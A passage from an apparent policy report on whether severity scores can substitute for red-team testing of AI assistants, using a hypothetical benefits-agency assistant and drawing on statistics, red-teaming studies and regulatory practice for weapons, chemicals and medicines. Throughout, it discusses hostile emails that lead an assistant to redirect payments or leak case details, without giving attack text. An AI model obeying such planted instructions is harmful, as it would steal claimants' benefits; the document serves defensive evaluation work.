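The second condition can fail even when both testers count the same way. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two assistants, and the evaluator judges about 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. If it makes more false alarms on the first assistant and misses more successful attacks on the second, the reported success rates could be 60 per cent for the first and 46 per cent for the second. The test attacks can also be invalid. One published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating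 apps successfully, which a model can answer without doing anything wrong.

### What a clean result shows

If none of 300 hostile emails works in a test, the rule of three, described earlier, puts the success rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the rate is only 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^1000).

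| True success rate per email | Clean attempts needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | In 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Testers would need to make about 58,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding.

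Attackers are also far more likely to succeed over many tries than in one. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. Only 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79 per cent of the challenges they took on. On the hardest challenge, the success rate was 0.03 per cent. A tester who made 300 attempts with that success rate would have a 91 per cent chance of failing every time, and might report that the system had withstood the attacks.

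The limit of 1 per cent also assumes 300 independent attempts. If the testers wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and an idea either always works or never does, they have in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence rises to 26 per cent. Evaluator error raises the limit too. If the evaluator misses half of the successes, 300 attempts with no recorded success only rule out rates above about 2 per cent.

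A more serious problem is that the limit covers only emails like the ones the testers sent. Suppose one hostile email in ten uses a trick the testers didn't know, and the trick works half the time. The real success rate is then at least 5 per cent, even though the limit is correct for the other nine emails. Sending another 3,000 emails of the old kind wouldn't reveal this gap. The studies of adaptive attacks described earlier found such gaps in most of the defences they examined.

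### Whether two teams find the same weaknesses

Chance alone can make two teams' results differ. If an assistant obeys 1.5 per cent of hostile emails, a team that sends 300 should expect four or five successes, but anywhere from one to nine would be unsurprising. Two equally skilled teams could therefore report success rates of 0.3 and 3 per cent for the same assistant.

Skilled testers also find different weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals each attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines for roughly ten hours. Each found between 3 and 13 genuine weaknesses, and together they found 49 different ones. Most testers found the same two, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two testers.

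The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the testers' findings overlapped. The ten testers made 69 valid findings. Eight testers found the most common weakness and six found the next most common, which leaves 55 findings for the other 47 weaknesses. If one tester found a weakness, the chance that another randomly chosen tester also found it was only about one in six.

Two teams attacking a single assistant would probably overlap more, since they couldn't spend their time on different machines. The study covered conventional networks, so a similar experiment on an AI assistant would be much more useful to an authorizing official. Still, an official with one team's report has little reason to assume it lists everything a second team would find.

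An agency can estimate how many weaknesses its testers have missed by hiring two teams that don't share notes. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's list. If it has also found 40 per cent of all the weaknesses, the total is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have missed six. Biologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate is likely to be too low for security tests, because both teams find the easy weaknesses.

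Teams may also share blind spots. According to *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way to red-team language models, testers with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the related criticism that in-house teams work from the developer's categories of harm and overlook those that users would describe.

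### Human and automated testers

Automation lets attackers keep trying without tiring. On Crucible, people who used it solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6 per cent for people who worked entirely by hand. Mulla and colleagues, who reported these figures, all work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and makes the red-teaming agent mentioned earlier. Their data can't show that automation caused the difference, because users chose whether to automate and those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also initially classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly would tend to count as manual users. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, manual attackers who succeeded did so about five times faster.

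The university experiment gives a better comparison because the people and the AI agents attacked the same network. The better version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, ranked second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11. The other version had only six valid findings out of 11. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had actually sent it back to the login page.

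The human testers and ARTEMIS also each found things the other missed. Eight people found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS had trouble using. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the people had abandoned because their browsers couldn't load it. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was knowing where to look. The agents ran on 2025 models, and newer models may have overcome some of these limits, but the benefits agency would still do well to use both human testers and software, with a person confirming each success the software reports.

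### Scope, test conditions and age

A red-team test can be accurate but cover too little. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component. An attacker could use both approaches, but a team that only writes prompts might conclude that the model resists hidden instructions and miss a well-known flaw in the software that opens attachments.

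Test conditions can distort results in either direction. In the university experiment, the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the testers got further than an outsider might have. The testers also had less time than the one or two weeks of a typical penetration test, which would have limited how far they got.

Simulated people are another source of error. Caban cites a study of a retail-service agent whose success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The study measured ordinary tasks, so the effect on attack success rates could be larger or smaller. Still, it suggests that the benefits agency shouldn't assume a language model playing the caseworker would catch as many false changes as a real one.

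Red-team results also go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because vendors often update or withdraw them without notice. The agency could rerun its saved emails after every known update, but with a small set it would detect only large changes. If a new model obeyed 3 per cent of hostile emails instead of 1.5 per cent, the agency would have to send about 1,500 emails to each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional significance test. With 300, it would expect four or five successes from the old model and nine from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

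New attacks can make a red-team report obsolete even if the assistant stays the same. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, and recommends continued monitoring and evaluation afterwards.

### Whether flawed tests make predictions acceptable

Because success rates are this fragile, a predicted score may be hardly worse than a poor red-team test. Suppose that an assistant has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious weakness. A clean result from a test that finds nine in ten such weaknesses lowers the chance to 9 per cent. If the test finds only one in ten, a clean result lowers it to 47 per cent. An official who insisted on the second test would delay the assistant and learn almost nothing from a clean result.

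But dropping that test doesn't improve the prediction. The chance is still about 50 per cent, and the official needs either a better test or an assistant with fewer powers.

Testers can also repair many faults in a test afterwards if they kept their records. Erez and colleagues improved the labels without sending any new attacks. A score computed from documents can't be repaired this way because there are no replies to relabel. A score extrapolated from other agencies' attack success rates also reflects any errors their evaluators made.

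Successful attacks deserve more trust than clean results. If a tester's email changes a bank account in the copy of the database, and a colleague can reproduce the change, they have shown that the weakness exists in that version of the assistant. A predicted score can't show this. Doubts about sample size or the choice of evaluator don't affect the finding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls such a result an "existence proof" and largely exempts it from the paper's criticism of success rates. The result doesn't establish how often the attack will work.

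Neither a low predicted score nor a clean red-team test can prove that a weakness is absent. The score may depend on a safeguard that doesn't work, and the testers may have missed the one malicious email that would have succeeded.

### What a strong red-team report contains

An official can rely on a red-team report only if someone else could check it and tell when it no longer applies. The table lists the minimum contents of such a report, with invented entries for the benefits assistant.

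| Contents | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| System tested | Exact model version, instructions, mail filter and permissions, identical to the live assistant except for invented claimants |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider who can send any number of emails but can't see the assistant's internal notes |
| Testers and effort | Two people from an outside firm, three weeks, with full knowledge of the mail filter |
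| Scope | Email text, attachments and the software that opens them; not the vendor's servers |
| Definition of success | A changed bank account in the copy of the database |
| Attempts and successes | 45 successes in 3,000 emails, from 60 different ideas tried 50 times each; the best idea worked 30 times |
| Evaluator error | For leaked case details, the evaluator caught 46 of 50 leaks and wrongly flagged 3 of 150 safe replies |
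| Repeatability | A second tester reproduced the best attack on another day |
| Records | Every email, reply and database change, with the settings used |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, filter, instructions or permissions, or a relevant new attack |

The entry for attempts shows why a single success rate isn't enough. The overall rate is 1.5 per cent, but a thief who learned the best idea would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

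Several of these items come from existing proposals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends that testers define the attacker and the success criteria, and report evaluator error separately for each system. Sinha and colleagues call for formal rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often a weakness can be triggered again in independent trials, and includes an expert audit of a sample of findings for false alarms. Keeping the records needn't be a burden, since software such as the agent Dheekonda and colleagues describe can log each attack and export the evidence.

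When people or language models label the results, the report should also give a chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban proposes his own threshold, an alpha of at least 0.80, for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, so meeting that threshold can't replace a comparison with careful human labels.

A report that testers found no successful attacks is nearly useless if it omits the number of attempts or the kinds of attack. Officials also need to know which model version the testers attacked to tell whether any reported success rate still applies. A report of one confirmed success can be much shorter. If an email caused an assistant to alter a record, for example, the email, the assistant's version and the altered record are enough to show that the weakness is real.

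## What evidence would justify substitution

An official can check a good red-team report against the testers' records. A predicted score for a system that nobody has attacked comes with no such records, so the official has to trust that the scoring method has been right about other systems. Regulators of weapons, chemicals and medicines have had to decide when a calculation can replace a test, and their rules differ a good deal.

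### Weapons

Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*), the Pentagon can't take a major weapon system beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed an operational test. The law excludes any assessment that relies exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of requirements, design specifications or other information in the programme's documents. A severity score computed from a weapon's design files would therefore not qualify as an operational test, however accurate it was.

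Testers may still use models alongside a live test, because the restriction only covers relying on models "exclusively". *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, calls for programmes to set out how they plan to accredit their models and simulations for use in operational testing.

Congress also set rules for who oversees and conducts the test. A Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must approve the plan and its funding in writing before testing starts. Afterwards the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and confirmed that the items actually tested are effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees can't help conduct the test unless the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. If the benefits agency followed these rules, the vendor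 couldn't red-team its own assistant for the authorization package, and someone other than the system owner would judge whether the attacks had been hard enough.

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) strongly endorsed the exclusion, noting that people typically build models and simulations before they have much operational experience. OWASP had similarly little experience when it set the AIVSS reductions for safeguards.

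The temptation to replace tests with models remains despite the rule. In a congressional conference report excerpted on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, members complained that Pentagon programmes were replacing real-world tests with models that nobody had verified or validated.

### Chemicals

Chemical regulators are more willing to accept a calculation. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as whether it causes mutations, from its molecular structure. In 2004, the OECD agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, which list five kinds of information that should accompany such a model before a regulator considers it. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented equivalent for a severity score.

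| OECD principle | Equivalent for a score covering hostile email |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | "An outsider's email changes a bank account", not "prompt injection risk" |
| An unambiguous algorithm | A published formula with a fixed version and rubric |
| A defined domain of applicability | Assistants that read email and query a database, but not voice agents |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictivity | Results for the systems used to set the weights, and separate results for other systems |
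| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | An explanation of why each factor should make an attack easier or more harmful |

Regulators then learned from experience that even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must fall within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should disregard the prediction unless someone can justify using it.

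In one of the OECD's examples, a legal rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above 0.10 mg per litre. An uncertain prediction of 0.09 is too close to that threshold to show whether the substance exceeds it. An AIVSS score of 6.9, just below the High range, would be just as unhelpful to an official who approves Medium systems and refuses High ones.

Another of its warnings applies even more directly to AI security. Some QSAR models check for molecular fragments that chemists associate with harm. When such a model predicts no effect, the substance may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model doesn't cover. Likewise, a low severity score can mean either that a system is hard to attack or that nobody has yet described the attack that works.

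Each authority decides how much uncertainty it will accept for each purpose, and the OECD suggests that the requirements may be looser for screening a database than for judging one substance. This somewhat supports using scores to choose which systems to test. For mutagenic impurities in medicines, an international guideline requires predictions from two kinds of model, one based on expert rules and one statistical.

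The OECD's experts also considered giving guidance on how to measure external predictivity, which is how well a model performs on substances that weren't used to build it. They left it out because, nearly two decades after the original principles, scientists still don't agree on the method. Anyone validating an AI severity score should expect similar disagreement, and will have to compare the score with tests that are less standardised.

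### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases the evidence it wants for a model on how much depends on the model. Under its non-binding guidance *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), drug developers state a question of interest and a context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. They then rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Model influence is the weight of the model's results compared with other evidence, and it is generally high when those results are the only support for the decision. The consequence rating combines how severe the harm would be with how likely the wrong decision is to cause it.

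Together these ratings set the level of model risk, which determines how thoroughly the developer must evaluate the model. FDA recommends writing down the success criteria beforehand. It encourages validation on independent data and considers this essential for some uses.

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes two hypothetical cases that closely resemble the dispute over severity scores. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. FDA rates the model risk as high because the model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone.

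In the second case, an AI system uses images to check how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could cause dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

Full substitution resembles the first case, since the score alone would determine which systems go untested. Tiered testing with random checks is closer to the second. A high rating doesn't rule out using a model, but FDA may ask for much more documentation and hold the model to stricter performance criteria.

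FDA's separate guidance on medical device simulations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers physics-based and mechanistic models, which can start from known laws, such as those for how metal bends under load. No comparable laws exist for how a language model will respond to a cleverly worded email, so the evidence that a severity score is credible has to come from comparisons with attack results.

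### Why attackers weaken the comparison

Attackers seek out the cases where a prediction is wrong, and they can try the same email on many systems. Trial participants don't do this, and a chemical doesn't become more toxic because a regulator relied on a model to approve it. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 low-scored assistants have a serious weakness. An official who approves one at random has a 1.5 per cent chance of picking a weak one, but a thief who emails all 1,000 can find all 15. If agencies publish their scores, the thief also gets a list of systems that probably nobody has tested.

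Validation results also last longer in chemistry than in AI security. A careful toxicity measurement from 2004 still describes the same molecule, whereas a new attack can make an unchanged assistant vulnerable. A laboratory can also confirm a molecule's structure, but some inputs to a severity score, such as how autonomous the assistant is, depend on how its owner describes it.

Weapons testing has the strictest rule of the three fields, and it is the only one in which an intelligent opponent looks for failures. This link may be partly coincidence, since the statute doesn't give adaptive enemies as the reason for the rule. Still, the FDA and OECD approaches can be applied to AI security only if each validation result is limited to a short period and a narrow scope.

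### Designing the validation study

As the earlier review of accuracy studies found, nobody has yet compared severity scores for deployed AI systems with what skilled attackers achieve against the same systems. A study making this comparison could begin with a random sample of systems of one kind awaiting authorization at several agencies. Assessors would score each system, and the organisers would lock the scores, the formula and the cut-off for approval before any testing. Otherwise, an assessor who heard that an assistant had obeyed a hostile email during testing might find reasons to raise its score.

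Owners also need a reason to care about the result. If they know the scores have no consequences, they have little incentive to describe their systems favourably, and the study will test the scores on more honest descriptions than owners would give in practice. Agencies could reduce this problem by offering a modest reward for a low score during the study, such as less paperwork.

Independent teams then attack every system in the sample, including those with low scores, because the score's misses all lie among them. Each system gets the same effort, say three weeks, from testers who don't know its score and so can't relax when it is low. (They will see the system's permissions, which may let them guess.)

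The outcome to measure is a demonstrated serious compromise. The organisers should specify in advance which harms count, such as redirecting a payment or reading a stranger's case, and how reliably an attack must work. Testers have to cause the harm in a copy of the system, and a colleague has to reproduce it.

The organisers would have to write their own standard for the testers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. A practical entry test would be to plant weaknesses in several systems and count how many each team finds.

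The organisers should withhold some results from the score's developers. The developers might set its weights using attacks on email assistants and website chatbots, but see no results from agents that process scanned documents until the final count. If the misses are concentrated among the document agents, the organisers can exclude those agents from the score's context of use. The organisers should also withhold the results for at least one family of attacks, such as instructions hidden in images. About six months later, the red teams should return with newly published attacks to measure how quickly the score goes out of date.

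The study should also compare AIVSS with a simple rule, such as "test every system that reads outside text and can change a record." If the rule misses no more vulnerable systems than AIVSS and clears as many sound ones, agencies may as well use the rule, since it needs no formula.

### How many systems to test

The main measure is the miss rate, the share of vulnerable systems that the score rates as acceptable. Sound systems don't affect it. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no misses among n vulnerable systems would be

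0.95^n,

which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. A study with 59 vulnerable systems and no misses therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 vulnerable systems, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

Nobody knows beforehand which systems are vulnerable, so the testers have to attack many more systems than the number of vulnerable ones they need. If one system in five is vulnerable, they need about 295 systems on average for the 5 per cent limit and 1,495 for the 1 per cent limit. A sample of 295 would contain the required 59 vulnerable systems only slightly more than half the time, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching 59 would take about 340 systems. If one system in 20 is vulnerable, the average for the 5 per cent limit rises to 1,180.

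A rule that allows no misses can reject good scores. A score with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of 59 vulnerable systems and failing the study. A larger study can allow one or two misses.

| Misses allowed | Vulnerable systems (total) to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a score with a 1% miss rate passes at 5% | Vulnerable systems (total) to show a rate below 1% |
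|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 (295) | 55% | 299 (1,495) |
| 1 | 93 (465) | 76% | 473 (2,365) |
| 2 | 124 (620) | 87% | 628 (3,140) |

The organisers have to pick a row before they start. If they kept adding systems after each miss until the total looked good, a poor score would get several chances to pass by luck.

At $60,000 a test, the price assumed in the tiering example, a study of 295 tests would cost $17.7 million and one of 1,495 tests would cost $89.7 million. Each test an agency later skips saves $60,000, so the smaller study recovers its cost only if agencies skip at least 295 tests before its result expires. That probably rules out a study by a single agency.

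Exposing a bad score costs much less. Under the rule that allows no misses, the organisers can stop at the first one. A score that misses 20 per cent of vulnerable systems, as the tiering example assumed, would on average produce its first miss at the fifth vulnerable system, which takes about 25 tests and $1.5 million to reach.

These sample sizes assume that the systems are independent, but many assistants run on the same few commercial models. Suppose each model serves ten of the vulnerable systems in the study, and that the score's errors on systems sharing a model have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

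1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8,

which raises 59 vulnerable systems to about 165, and the total to roughly 830.

A single overall result can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of assistant. If the 59 vulnerable systems were divided evenly among five kinds, each kind would have about 12. Finding no misses among 12 shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below 22 per cent.

The limits of 5 and 1 per cent are conventional, and an official could instead derive a limit from the potential loss. Under the assumptions of the tiering example, skipping a test on a low-scored system that could lose $1.35 million makes financial sense if the score's miss rate is below about 17 per cent. Showing that the rate is this low takes 17 vulnerable systems with no misses, or about 85 systems in total. For a possible loss of $10 million, the miss rate has to be below about 2.1 per cent, which takes 138 vulnerable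 systems with no misses, or about 690 in total. These calculations don't account for hardship to claimants or for one attack breaking many systems at once.

### Calibration and the share cleared

If every system were scored High, the miss rate would be zero, but no red-team test could be skipped. The study therefore also has to report how many sound systems receive low scores. Suppose 59 of the 295 systems in the sample are vulnerable and all 59 are scored High, while 80 per cent of the 236 sound systems receive low scores. Testers have then broken none of the roughly 189 systems with low scores.

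An official deciding whether to authorize a new low-scored system mainly wants to know what share of low-scored systems are vulnerable. With no vulnerable systems found among 189 low-scored ones, the rule of three puts that share below about 1.6 per cent. Unlike the miss rate, this share depends on how common vulnerable systems are overall, so an agency that buys riskier products can't assume the same figure applies.

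Calibration means that stated probabilities match what happens. If the score's developers claim that systems in some range have a 5 per cent chance of a serious weakness, testers should be able to break about 5 per cent of them. AIVSS scores are ordinal and don't include probabilities, so the developers would first have to derive them from earlier results. Even then, the check would need a lot of data, because a sample of 200 systems with a true risk of 5 per cent could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 16 vulnerable ones.

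### What imperfect testers do to the result

Testers overlook some weaknesses, and the effect on the study depends on which ones. If they miss the same proportion of weak systems at every predicted score, the scores' measured miss rate stays about right, but the study needs more systems. For example, if testers find only 45 per cent of weak systems, the study needs about 656 systems instead of 295.

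More worryingly, testers and scores may overlook the same vulnerable systems. Both may start from the same public catalogues of attacks, so an unfamiliar weakness would tend to produce both a low score and a clean test. The table shows the effect in a study of 500 systems, 100 of them vulnerable. Of the vulnerable systems, 80 receive high scores and 20 receive low ones, so the score's true miss rate is 20 per cent.

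| Weak systems found among the 80 scored high | Weak systems found among the 20 scored low | Miss rate the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 20% |
| 72 (90%) | 9 (45%) | 11% |
| 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 3% |

In the last row, weak testing makes a poor score look excellent. The same bias undermines a study with no misses. If testers are half as good at breaking weak systems with low scores as at breaking weak systems with high scores, 59 successes without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 9.5 per cent. If they are a tenth as good, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 34 per cent.

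The organisers can check for this bias by having a second team, using different methods, retest some of the low-scored systems that passed. In the middle row, 11 of the 331 systems that passed are weak. If the second team detected 45 per cent of the weak systems it tested, retesting 100 of the 331 would give it about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one. Planted weaknesses also help if the organisers put unusual ones in low-scored systems.

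False alarms in red-team testing make a severity score look worse than it is. If testers report a compromise in 1 per cent of sound systems, a study with 320 sound, low-scored systems would wrongly record about three misses, enough to fail a good score. This is the main reason to require a second tester to reproduce every reported compromise.

### Conditions for accepting and withdrawing a score

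A score that passed the study would be credible only for systems and decisions like those studied. An agency could state the score's context of use in one sentence: "Read-only tools that take in no outside text may skip red-team testing for up to six months if their AIVSS version 0.8 score, with no reduction for safeguards, is below 4.0." A tool that later gained the ability to send email would no longer be read-only, so it would lose the exemption whatever its score.

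An independent assessor also has to verify the inputs to the predicted score. The assessor can check permissions and network access by logging in and trying a forbidden action. If an input can't be confirmed without attacking the system, as with the strength of a mail filter, the assessor should enter the worst possible value.

The approval has to expire when the model changes, even if the score stays the same. A new attack is harder to handle because its publication doesn't change any of the agency's files. If the study's organisers kept copies of the low-scored systems, they could test the new attack on them within days, and agencies could suspend the exemption if any failed. Copies that depend on a vendor's hosted model will work only as long as the vendor keeps that model running.

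Random audits of exempt systems, which the tiering scheme already includes, would show whether the score still works. Suppose the study supported a claim that at most 1.6 per cent of low-scored systems are vulnerable, and agencies audit 50 of them. Even if the claim is true, the chance of finding at least one vulnerable system is up to 55 per cent, but the chance of finding three or more is under 5 per cent. A third vulnerable system would therefore be good evidence that the claim no longer holds and a reasonable point at which to withdraw the score.

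After the first miss, the agency should find out why the score was wrong and suspend the exemption for every system with the same feature. If the attack transfers easily to other exempt systems, the agency should withdraw the score at once. It shouldn't wait for the third miss, because audits are slow to reveal a decline. If the share of vulnerable systems rose to 5.9 per cent and testers found nine in ten of them, 50 audits would turn up three or more only about half the time.

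### The benefits assistant and an internal search tool

Suppose the benefits agency also has a tool that finds passages in its published policy manual and shows them to staff with a link to the original page. Only the policy office can edit the manual. The tool can't see claimants' cases, change anything or connect to outside systems.

| | Benefits assistant | Internal search tool |
|---|---|---|
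| Who can send it hostile text | Anyone with an email address | Staff, chiefly those who edit the manual |
| Consequence of a wrong approval | High: stolen benefits | Low: a misleading passage that staff can check |
| Inputs an assessor can verify without an attack | Permissions, but not resistance to hostile email | Permissions, network access and the source of every document |
| Systems available for a validation study | Probably few, because they must be able to change payments | Probably many |

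The assistant couldn't qualify for substitution, because it scores High until someone has validated its safeguards under realistic attack. Even if the score were perfectly validated, the assistant would still need red-team testing. A different score might one day replace testing for such systems, and the miss rate required by the financial calculation above isn't absurdly low. But a study to validate that score would need at least 85 assistants that can redirect payments, and with four model updates a year, much of the evidence could be out of date before the testers finished.

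The search tool could qualify for an exemption from red-team testing if a study validated the score on similar tools. By FDA's reasoning, the model risk would be about medium, because the score would be the only evidence about attacks but a mistake would do little harm. The agency would have to confirm directly that the tool is isolated, and end the exemption if the tool started to index claimants' letters.

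No score has passed such a study, so the official can't yet cite one to justify leaving the tool untested. She can still skip the test because it would cost more than the worst plausible loss, and she should record that as the reason. A validated score would be more useful for systems with moderate stakes, such as the agency's assistant that reads cases and drafts letters, where whether to skip the test depends on how likely a serious weakness is.
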